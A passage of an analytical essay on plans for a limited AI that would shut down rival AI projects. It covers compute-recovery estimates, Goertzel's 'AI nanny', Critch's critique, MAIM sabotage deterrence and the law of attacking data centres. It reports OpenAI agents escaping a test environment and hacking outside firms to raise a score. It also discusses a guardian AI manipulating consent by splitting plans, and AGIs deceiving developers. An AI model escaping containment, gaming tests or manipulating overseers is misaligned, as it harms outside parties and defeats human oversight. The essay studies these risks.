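| 1% | 3.3× | 16× | 1.2 |
| 1% | 3.3× | 60× | 0.9 |

These figures could be too low, because destroying compute may also undo some of the gains in efficiency. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). For small training runs, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a technique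 improves efficiency only 1.1-fold in a small run but fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone left with little compute would lose most of that benefit.

However, 1% of the world's compute is still a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, so the surviving 1% would be equivalent to about 150,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 in September 2024. A single project that gathered the surviving chips could therefore train models at close to the scale of the recent frontier, though this would be much harder if the chips were scattered among thousands of owners.

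The calculation also assumes that rebuilding starts from the surviving chips, which makes sense only if the chip factories are gone too. If capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. Factories that kept running at the past year's pace would therefore replace most of the loss within a year. With efficiency also tripling each year, the old level would return in about eight months. Closing only the leading laboratories would cause an even shorter delay. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to them. If half of the world's compute survived and others put it to the same use, the illustrative growth rates would restore the old level in under five months.

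Stopping efficiency research would be hard because it would mean restricting work on data as well as model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of the methods and datasets published each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. At that pace, better data alone makes training about 1.5 times more efficient each year. A ban that covered only new designs would therefore prevent a return to the old level for about 4.2 years instead of 6.6. To get the full 6.6 years, a guard would also have to stop people from collecting, filtering and sorting text, which looks much like ordinary office work.

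### Has progress sped up?

*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and METR analyzed 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

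The slow period was probably abnormal, so we cannot simply divide the 2.6 years by seven and conclude that a single intervention would now gain just over four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them must have come from later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. In that case, the steep fall is a one-time catch-up and will level off. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

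Loss also does not measure a large part of progress. When Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

Tests of what finished models can do are therefore a useful check, and most show that progress began to speed up before 2026. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of the tasks models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with every seven months on METR's older estimate. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. None of these measures gives a value for *k* or *g*, but together they suggest that the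 old level would be more likely to return in under 2.6 years than to take longer.

### Why a six-week delay may buy only days

Anthropic announced a much milder intervention on 30 November 2026, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

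The estimate is much smaller than 2.6 years because Anthropic is giving up much less. The company keeps its chips, and its researchers keep working. Their discoveries during the six weeks can go into the postponed model, which may start late but turn out better. The example with the disabled chips removes 99% of everyone's hardware, including what they use for experiments. Delaying training therefore gains little time unless research slows down as well.

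Slowing research directly seems to work better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one, as part of a wider plan for regulating AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new model in turn, but it is still short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project's own model, so they do not independently confirm the group's estimates.

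Whether the protection would last long enough depends on what people need the time for. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, because nobody is close to knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. An intervention that provided 2.6 more years would be long enough for the reduction in risk Amodei describes, but much too short for the larger one Lifland has in mind.

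### What a guard would have to watch

One way to extend the protection is to intervene again whenever the old level returns. At 2.6 years each, twenty years of protection would take eight interventions. Each would have to disable 99% of what people had rebuilt since the last one. After the first, people would know what to expect and could hide or scatter their chips.

A guard that never left could instead limit how much compute people have. But if efficiency kept tripling every year, the guard would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. After ten years, about 250 H100s could do the work that 15 million do today. The trend is very unlikely to last that long, particularly if many efficiency gains depend on large training runs. Even a slower trend would force the guard to watch smaller and smaller sites, and eventually equipment of the kind ordinary businesses own. This is one reason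 Goertzel gave his AI nanny the ability to monitor the whole world.

### Whether the guard would keep reading its goals the same way

A guard that runs for decades has to apply its original instructions to a world its designers never saw. In a comment on *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a post on the online forum LessWrong about Goertzel's essay, the user jimrandomh argued that an AI's goals can drift even if it never rewrites itself, because the world changes and so do the definitions the AI uses to make sense of it.

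Under Goertzel's rule, the nanny should avoid anything a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If, after sixty years, some people had uploaded their minds and made thousands of copies of themselves, the nanny would have to decide whether each copy counted as a person. If it decided that they all did, a few uploaders could outnumber everyone else, and the same rule, with its wording unchanged, would permit very different actions.

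The commenter also pointed out that whether people oppose a plan depends heavily on how someone presents it. The nanny could divide an objectionable plan into innocent-looking pieces, or choose one too complicated for anyone to understand. Decades of good service might also lead most people to trust it so much that they objected to nothing, which would remove the restraint without any fault in the nanny.

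Jimrandomh considered the nanny's openness to correction a security hole, since an AI that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones. Letting only a few trustworthy people correct it might help, but they would have to stay sane and keep their values through very long lives.

Goertzel addressed a related worry, that the nanny might replace its goals with selfish ones. He argued that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no automatic tendency to change them. Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to an AI competing with others of roughly equal strength, and the nanny would have no equals.

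Goertzel's reply about selfishness is reasonable, but it does not address drift, because the nanny in the uploading example still has its original goals. His answer to Omohundro is weaker, because an AI with no competitors can still gain by gathering resources if they make success slightly more certain, as in the example of the AI that keeps checking whether a training run has ended. He did advise getting a feel for how a nanny behaves before giving it much power. Such a trial would reveal misreadings that show up in the first few years, but not those that depend on future inventions.

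Jimrandomh saw more merit in capping an AI's intelligence for a short time, as a safeguard while developers build and test it. Over a shorter period, the world changes less and the AI has less to reinterpret. This favors designs that finish quickly and makes Goertzel's term of up to 200 years look particularly risky.

### Handing over to a better AI

Jimrandomh could not see how the nanny could prepare to hand over to a more intelligent AI while preventing technologies that threatened its work. An AI able to take over from the nanny would be such a technology, and developing it would take years of research and prototypes, any of which might be dangerous.

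In the same discussion, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on risks from AI, suggested that the nanny should prevent only "unauthorized/unsupervised" progress. An approved project could then work on the successor while the nanny blocked everyone else. This removes the contradiction, but it allows one project to do the most dangerous research, and the nanny would have to supervise it.

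Supervision becomes harder as the project succeeds. When someone asked how the nanny would spot a technology smarter than itself, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person overseeing a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison works while the nanny is watching people, but near the handover it would be watching a system at least as intelligent as itself, and possibly far more intelligent. To approve the successor, the nanny or the people advising it would have to know that the new AI's goals were good, and the extra time was meant for solving that problem.

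A mistake in either direction would be serious. If the nanny approved a successor too easily, a badly aligned superintelligence would take over with no rival left to oppose it. If it required more certainty than anyone could provide, its term would end with no acceptable successor, and it would still have instructions to hand over control.

### Temporary powers that become permanent

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. Richard Kennaway, another commenter on LessWrong, answered that temporary measures in politics tend not to end. Sir Robert Peel introduced Britain's present income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament still renews it every year.

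The income tax example shows that an expiry date does little to end a power that is useful and easy to renew. Parliament could still let the tax lapse next year if it were willing to find the money elsewhere, and it can repeal the tax while it is in force. A guardian AI could be harder to end early, since Goertzel's nanny would not let anyone shorten its term.

Renewing a guardian would also be easier to justify than renewing a tax. If its term ended after twenty years without a disaster, supporters could say it had prevented one, while opponents could say there had never been much danger. This record would be consistent with both claims, and switching the guardian off to test them could be fatal. Officials would probably extend the term, and their successors would face the same choice with no better evidence.

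Goertzel did not regard this as a reason to reject the idea. He suggested that if people had to relaunch the nanny, they could give it a better condition for ending its rule. He called the idea odious, but he said the same of government, which he thought people needed because life without it would be worse. That comparison favours Kennaway, because governments have lasted for thousands of years and nobody expects them to end when people become more mature.

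### How a protected group might still rush

Even a guard that worked perfectly and ended on the right terms might not give anyone time to think. Cederborg reaches this conclusion from the scenario of the time-buying AI, whose makers have enhanced their own intelligence and can launch a sovereign by majority vote. The argument goes as follows:

1. The group enhances itself in stages, and as a precaution it tries each new method on only a quarter of its members.
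2. When the AI uploads them, they already have a popular proposal for a sovereign. Nobody has found a serious flaw in it, but they plan to study it for a very long time before they decide.
3. The most recently enhanced members realise that the latest method has changed their values. The others could discover this at any moment and vote to take away their say.
4. If they wait, they will probably lose their influence over many details of the sovereign, such as how it settles disagreements and who can switch it off. If they launch now, they keep that influence but risk a flaw that nobody has noticed.
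5. They are the most capable minds in the group and probably its best persuaders. They can also give honest reasons for haste, since the next round of enhancement might change people's values even more.
6. They persuade a majority, and the group launches a sovereign whose goal nobody has properly examined.

Since the newest members are a quarter of the group, they would need to win over just over a third of the rest. Cederborg says they might instead confess and hope for the best, especially if they thought a hidden flaw was likely.

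Cederborg argues that people clever enough to build the time-buying AI might still miss a flaw in the sovereign's goal, because building an AI that pursues a goal and judging whether the goal is good are different skills, just as putting a man on the moon is different from predicting what the project will do to society. Flaws in such goals can also stay hidden for years. One well-known proposal was a version of Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It gave extra influence to people who value hurting others, and the more harm they wanted to do, the more influence they got, but this went unnoticed for a long time.

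The same pressure can arise among ordinary people without any secret. In Cederborg's referendum version, a launch needs two-thirds of the public vote. Suppose 70% favour one kind of sovereign, but their share falls by one percentage point a year as a group with different values grows. After four years they have 66% and can no longer win, so they have about three years to launch the sovereign they want, even though the AI may be able to protect them forever.

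Cederborg admits that every added detail makes the scenario less likely. It is meant to refute the claim that a group safe from its rivals will certainly have plenty of time, and one plausible counterexample is enough for that. It does not show that a rush is likely, or that better rules could not prevent one. For example, a rule that nobody may launch a sovereign for fifty years would remove the reward for acting in the third year. Goertzel is willing to make everyone wait out the nanny's term, which has this unexpected advantage. But such a rule would also block a good successor, and rival factions could spend the fifty years fighting over who would control the vote at the end.

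Cederborg originally called the time-buying AI a "pivotal act AI" in the post's title, and a commenter objected that an act is not pivotal unless it buys ample time. Another commenter disagreed, citing Arbital's example of uploading fifty researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might fail. Arbital's definition supports this reply, since it sets no minimum delay.

Cederborg changed the title anyway, for a different reason. Stopping every rival project makes extinction less likely, but it may also make it more likely that someone builds a sovereign with a terrible goal, which Cederborg thinks could be far worse than extinction. Launching the time-buying AI might therefore do more harm than good, in which case it would not be pivotal in Arbital's sense. Whether it does more harm than good depends on what its controllers would do with the extra years, as well as on how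 many years it would buy.

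## How would rival companies and states respond?

If a company plans to build a limited AI to shut down every other AI project, its competitors and their governments can react as soon as they hear of the plan, perhaps years before the system works. Their reactions could increase the danger even if nobody ever finishes the system.

### What the plan does to its own company

Andrew Critch made this case in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He imagines an institution that intends to use a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He counts much more than violence as force. The AGI might break into competitors' computers and destroy their data, or send out tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without directly hurting anyone. It might run media campaigns to get competitors closed by law, or show what it can do and tell them to shut down "or else".

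Critch expects an institution trying to stop dangerous AI development to have trouble with outsiders first, because it has to hire people who will accept a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. These people will find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith, and those institutions will stop wanting to work with them. This would hurt a limited AI project in particular, because with political support a weaker and safer AI might be enough, while a project that alienates everyone needs a more powerful one.

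Distrust then spreads inside the team. As the team grows, colleagues know each other less well, and some leave for the institutions they were supposed to oppose. A new employee who questions the plan starts to look like an outsider. In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argues from a chief executive's point of view that developers willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might also sneak the AGI out on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer.

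If the team gets a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use the system quickly, before competitors can shut the team down or prepare a defence. Many safeguards for a limited AI, such as having operators approve each step, work only if the operators take their time.

News of the plan reaches other companies, often through departing staff, and frightens them. They expect one winner to take everything, so they race to keep some control over the future and to apply their own ideas about safety. They may also fear for their lives, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure people. Critch thinks both fears lead companies to take more desperate risks, so the plan would speed up the race it was meant to end.

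These are predictions, and Critch offers no cases to test them. By his account, no successful AI company had such a plan in 2022. One commenter doubted that the plan would speed up the race much, because companies already had overwhelming reasons to race. Events in 2026 partly support the commenter, because ordinary competition was enough to put companies under intense pressure. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure."

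The damage to cooperation is probably more serious. Companies that slow down together have to trust one another not to use the time to prepare an attack, and few would trust a company known to be planning one. Keeping the plan secret would not help much, because outsiders would expect a company preparing to seize power to have the same closed research, tight security and long lead that MIRI wanted for a task-directed AI project.

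### Where Critch says the argument fails

Critch had heard the same argument for such plans from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that causes extinction.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to develop ways of destroying the other projects' hardware.

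Critch accepts the first step, and he would accept the second if "the group allows" were replaced with "the world allows". The conclusion follows only if nobody but the first group can stop the other projects, and neither step establishes that. Critch argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities long before it has AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can then help regulate AI. He agrees that humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't agree that AGI companies should be the ones planning to do it.

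Defenders of pivotal acts accept the missing premise. The commenter who wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan explained that these defenders are worried about extinction while most organisations are not. Telling them that the problem is the United Nations' job does not help if they cannot get the United Nations to care. On this view, they are much more pessimistic than Critch about persuading anyone, but have not made a mistake in logic. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) is also pessimistic. It grants that a competent worldwide collaboration would be ideal, but says that without one the job "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

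Another commenter supported this pessimism by citing gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Governments had seen frightening demonstrations and had plenty of ideas for regulation, yet they had not banned the research. A ban on dangerous AI should be harder, because AI makes far more money and its dangers are harder to see. The commenter also thought that a group acting alone was much more likely to succeed. Critch objected that this left out the harm done by years of intending to act alone. The commenter replied that even allowing for how others would react to that intention, acting alone was still "multiple orders of magnitude" more likely to succeed, but gave no calculation.

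A third participant asked what the group would do the day after it melted the world's GPUs. Every government would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories, so the group would need an AI that could defeat every army. This seems to be the best objection to acting alone, because the group would have to either approach governments before the attack or fight them afterward.

### What happened when companies showed what AI could do

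Critch's alternative depends on outsiders responding to demonstrations. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* who had raised gain-of-function research later conceded that the original scepticism looked a little less justified, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research, though they still had not banned it.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score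 on a security test. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked with White House officials about the need to slow down.

This is close to the sequence Critch predicted, in which companies reveal surprising abilities and influential people start to act. So far, it shows that governments will listen, but not that they will stop anyone. Axios also describes two obstacles to stopping: about 40% of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. "Humanity should do X" now has some powerful supporters, but still no government that is both willing to enforce it on its own companies and able to get its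 rivals to do the same.

### Why a state might sabotage the project

States can respond with sabotage as well as faster research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state which comes close to dominating the world through AI invites sabotage from rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics.

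One argument starts from the claim that a state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals would then survive only if it let them, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the superintelligence. They therefore have a reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds, whether or not they expect its builders to stay in control. A state that foresees this has less reason to try to pull far ahead.

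Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, rivals threaten to sabotage a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. Rivals might start by secretly spoiling training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger the paper proposes is an *intelligence recursion*, in which a huge number of AIs design the next generation of AI without human help.

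Suppose an American project announces that its AI will disable other AI projects and do nothing else. Even if the project keeps this promise, China loses its advanced AI while the United States keeps at least one very powerful system. An AI that can get into every well-guarded data centre can probably also get into China's military computers. Hendrycks and Khoja write that Russia would not "take solace" in American assurances that a superintelligence was only for peaceful purposes. A country with its own AI projects would be even less reassured to hear that the system would be used only against AI projects.

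Such a promise is also hard to make binding. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that once a state has a decisive strategic advantage, other countries can no longer pressure it to keep its word. One possible remedy is to instruct the AI not to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without this rule. Delaney suspects that the United States would not want to constrain itself this much. The remedy would also work only if designers can make the AI follow the rule reliably and China can confirm that they have done so.

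An AI meant to stop every other AI project gives every state with an AI industry a reason to interfere, and one successful saboteur may be enough. If five states each had an independent 20% chance of stopping the project building this AI, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 67%.

### When a rival would act

A simple rule shows what a promise would have to achieve. Let *p* be the chance, in the rival's judgment, that the project will disable it. Let *L* be the loss it would suffer and *C* the cost of acting against the project, including the risk of retaliation. If acting would remove the danger, the rival acts when

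p × L > C

If the rival sees a 30% chance of losing 100, its expected loss is 30. Acting costs 20, which is less, so the rival acts. It would hold back only if it put the chance below 20%, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss (C/L).

A promise to keep the system narrow does not raise the cost of sabotage or reduce the harm of being disabled, so it helps only if it lowers *p* far enough. If it lowers the rival's estimate from 30% to 25%, the expected loss is still greater than the cost, and the rival still acts. The project's true intentions are not part of the rule, so a sincere project that nobody believes will face the same attack as a dishonest one.

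The project would find it hard to convince a rival that it is honest. Suppose the rival thinks an honest project would have a 5% chance of disabling it, perhaps by accident, and a dishonest one a 50% chance. If it thinks the project is 44% likely to be honest, it puts its overall chance of being disabled at about 30%. To bring that below 20%, the project must raise the rival's belief in its honesty above two-thirds. The rival learns nothing from an announcement that a dishonest project would also make. The project needs to offer evidence that an honest project would be more than two and a half times as likely as a dishonest one to provide. Opening its data centres to the rival's inspectors might count, since a dishonest project would have more to hide.

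The rule also assumes that sabotage works. If sabotage would only halve the chance that the project disables the rival, it would save the rival an expected loss of 15, less than the cost of 20, so the rival would do nothing. Much of the published criticism of MAIM concerns how well sabotage would work and how much it would cost.

### Would states carry out the threat?

A state has to know what to look for before it can make the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. AI advances in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that an intelligence recursion is a very late point to react, because a rival might have too little time to notice it and respond. MIRI would prefer an earlier, more easily observed limit, such as making advanced chips or gathering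 large amounts of compute in one place.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats can also deter. American generals have indicated that they would respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the US power grid. This is a fair reply, although a vague limit is also easier to cross by mistake. If a project openly intends to disable its rivals, their problem is easier because they do not have to guess its purpose from the size of its data centres.

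Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve much. MIRI notes that developers can return to an earlier saved version if a training run goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research institute RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

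Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a project. It can slow the project and force it to spend money on protection, and today's largest data centres are too big and too hot to move underground easily. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly defends deterrence as a way to slow AI development, though probably not to halt it for good. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

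A delay might be enough to ruin a limited AI project's plan. Turchin expected a state's lead from narrow AI to last perhaps no more than a year, so a six-month delay could use up half of it. A company only three months ahead would fall behind, unless its rivals were also sabotaging each other.

A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could face devastating retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues earlier warned that MAIM could become "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research almost to the point of paranoia and ready to start a war over a misreading.

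Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would reduce them through talks, agreed steps of escalation and inspections. They are right that states would fear each other's AI projects even without a theory of deterrence. But a standing threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide their projects, which makes misreadings more likely. MIRI considers the hope for inspections circular, because a state could not threaten sabotage until it had observed a violation, and it would need the inspections to observe one.

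The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor is. The RAND critics called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is coercive and that sabotage is self-defence. A group planning a pivotal act would justify its plan in the same way, by saying it was protecting everyone from reckless developers. A rival state and the group could each sincerely call their own actions defensive, and neither would see a reason to back down.

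Deterrence also fails if the threat is real but the other side does not believe it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Mowshowitz argues that each state must be confident that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and would act. States have little reason for this confidence, because preventive strikes have been rare even when they would have made strategic sense. North Korea, for example, correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. A limited AI project might also bet that no rival would stop it, and be wrong.

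Delaney roughly estimates the likelihood of this whole account, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The first two estimates together imply a 42% chance of such sabotage, and all three imply about a 25% chance of the full account. These are one researcher's judgments about an ordinary race to superintelligence. A project that openly aimed to shut down Chinese AI would probably make both China's fear and its sabotage more likely.

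### Rivals that hide, harden or speed up

A rival that decides not to attack can still make its AI development harder for a limited AI to stop. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI and to watch each other's progress closely. Above all, he wants them to make themselves harder to hurt by dispersing, concealing and protecting their AI systems so that nobody could expect to disable them in one strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting it.

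Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly gains power over all the others. Pretraining loss fell faster in 2026, which is some evidence against this, although much of the speedup may be a one-time catch-up. If Mazarr is right, rivals have less reason to attack a limited AI project, but the project is also unlikely to get far enough ahead to stop them from developing dangerous AI.

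Measures that make computing more resilient would also protect dangerous AI projects. In the earlier example, an intervention that left 1% of the world's compute delayed them by about 2.6 years. If dispersal and protection let 10% survive, the delay would be only about 1.3 years. To restore the full 2.6 years, a guardian would need more power to find and disable the compute its rivals had hidden, which would make it harder to align and more frightening to everyone else.

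A rival can also benefit from protecting itself when its fear is too low to justify an attack. In the example above, a rival that put its risk at 15% would not attack, because its expected loss of 15 is less than the 20 it would lose by attacking. But if it could reduce the risk to 10% by spending 3 on protecting its data centres, its expected loss would fall by 5, for a net gain of 2. A promise convincing enough to prevent sabotage might therefore not stop rivals from preparing defences against the limited AI.

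Rivals could also try to finish first. In a mathematical model from RAND, a state deciding whether to speed up weighs the advantage it expects from being first against the risks it sees in AGI. A project designed to disable its rivals makes being first more valuable. States that were moving cautiously because they feared losing control of AGI might then decide that going slowly was riskier than speeding up.

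## Who could legitimately authorise such a system?

A limited AI that closed other people's laboratories would use a power that most people accept only from a court or a government, so whoever switched it on would need some right to do so. The candidates are the company that built it, one state's security agency, a coalition of states and a world body.

The word "legitimate" can mean several things. When Critch used it in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, a commenter compared it to calling a Covid test "not legitimate", which could mean that the test doesn't work, that the regulator hasn't approved it, or that the boss won't allow it. Critch agreed, and wrote instead about efforts from "a broader base of consensual actors". For a limited AI, it helps to ask separately whether the law permits its use, whether the people affected have agreed, and whether anyone could stop the operators if they misused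 it. A secret state programme might be legal at home even though nobody abroad had agreed to it and no outsider could stop it.

### Four possible authorities

Critch met at least a dozen people who seriously thought an AI company should stop dangerous AI development by force, "because otherwise it won't get done". The company would have the system first and would not need to persuade anyone. But its only authority would come from owning the system, which gives it no rights over anyone else's. Shutting down its rivals would also give it a monopoly, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was acting to prevent harm or to gain power.

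Critch would give emergency shutdown powers to humanity rather than to AI developers, for emergencies such as an AGI that has leaked onto the internet or a country that is developing AGI unsafely. One tool he considers suitable is a non-nuclear device that destroys electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and does much less other damage than explosives. He particularly objects to using an AGI for the attack, because it might be deceiving its developers. This division of roles is sensible, but humanity is not an organisation, so someone still has to decide who would keep the devices.

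Turchin's candidate is the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower. Its authority comes from national law and, in a democracy, indirectly from voters, but neither gives it authority over other countries. Turchin lists many dangers. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. If it won, it might become a corrupt, totalitarian world government, and its opponents might turn to catastrophic terrorism. It would more likely act from nationalistic or sectarian motives than from concern for AI safety. Officials might also run the system for private profit, and Turchin expects such a "mafia state" to make poor long-term decisions because it cares mainly about its own survival. Secrecy would make these dangers worse, since nobody outside the agency would know its real aims.

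A coalition of states could claim the consent of its members. *Article XII* of a draft treaty, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shows how this might work. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publicly explain what it is targeting and when it will stop. The treaty's executive council reviews each action afterwards.

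MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defends a similar article. It argues that comparable agreements often leave the threat of force implicit, but that stating it openly clarifies the incentives and lets the treaty limit the use of force. This is an advantage over a secret programme. But under *Article XII* a single member can judge the evidence and act before the council reviews its decision. The article also covers countries that never joined, so the main danger is that a few powerful members will use the treaty to police everyone else.

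A world body would have the widest authority. Goertzel accepted that his AI nanny would need something like a world government, and he expected the great powers to find cooperation much easier once their leaders understood the risks. His other route, a "proactive assertion of power" by one party, might get the nanny installed, but only cooperation would make the installation legitimate.

The United Nations Security Council is the existing body that comes closest to having this authority. Under the UN Charter, it can declare a threat to the peace, order countries to cut economic relations and communications, and authorise military force if those measures are inadequate. UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Such an order needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto it. The Council could therefore act against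 a small country's AI project, but not against the largest projects unless their own governments agreed. The United States tried to avoid the same problem in 1946 with its Baruch Plan, which proposed an international atomic authority whose punishments no country could veto, but the Soviet Union rejected it. A world body without a veto would avoid the deadlock, but if it became tyrannical, there might be no outside power left to oppose it.

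### The law on disabling a foreign data centre

Suppose one country's intelligence agency uses a limited AI to break into a privately owned data centre abroad. The AI turns off the cooling, the chips overheat, and a training run is cut short without anyone being hurt.

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state, but governments disagree about when a cyberattack counts as force. According to an opinion article in The National (2026), a UN working group negotiated for five years and then, after some countries objected, dropped a sentence that would have clarified this. The case for calling a cyberattack force is stronger if it causes physical damage. Many lawyers think the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges was a use of force, though no state had officially said so when Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen discussed it in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data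 Volume* (2024). If the AI only corrupted training data, the attack would probably not count as force.

If overheating the chips does count as force, the agency needs one of three exceptions. The other state can consent, the Security Council can authorise the attack, or the agency's state can act in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. The first two are missing here, and Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an armed attack on the United States. *Article XII* claims a right of self-defence against anyone building superintelligence, but on Corn and Jensen's reading that claim would probably fail.

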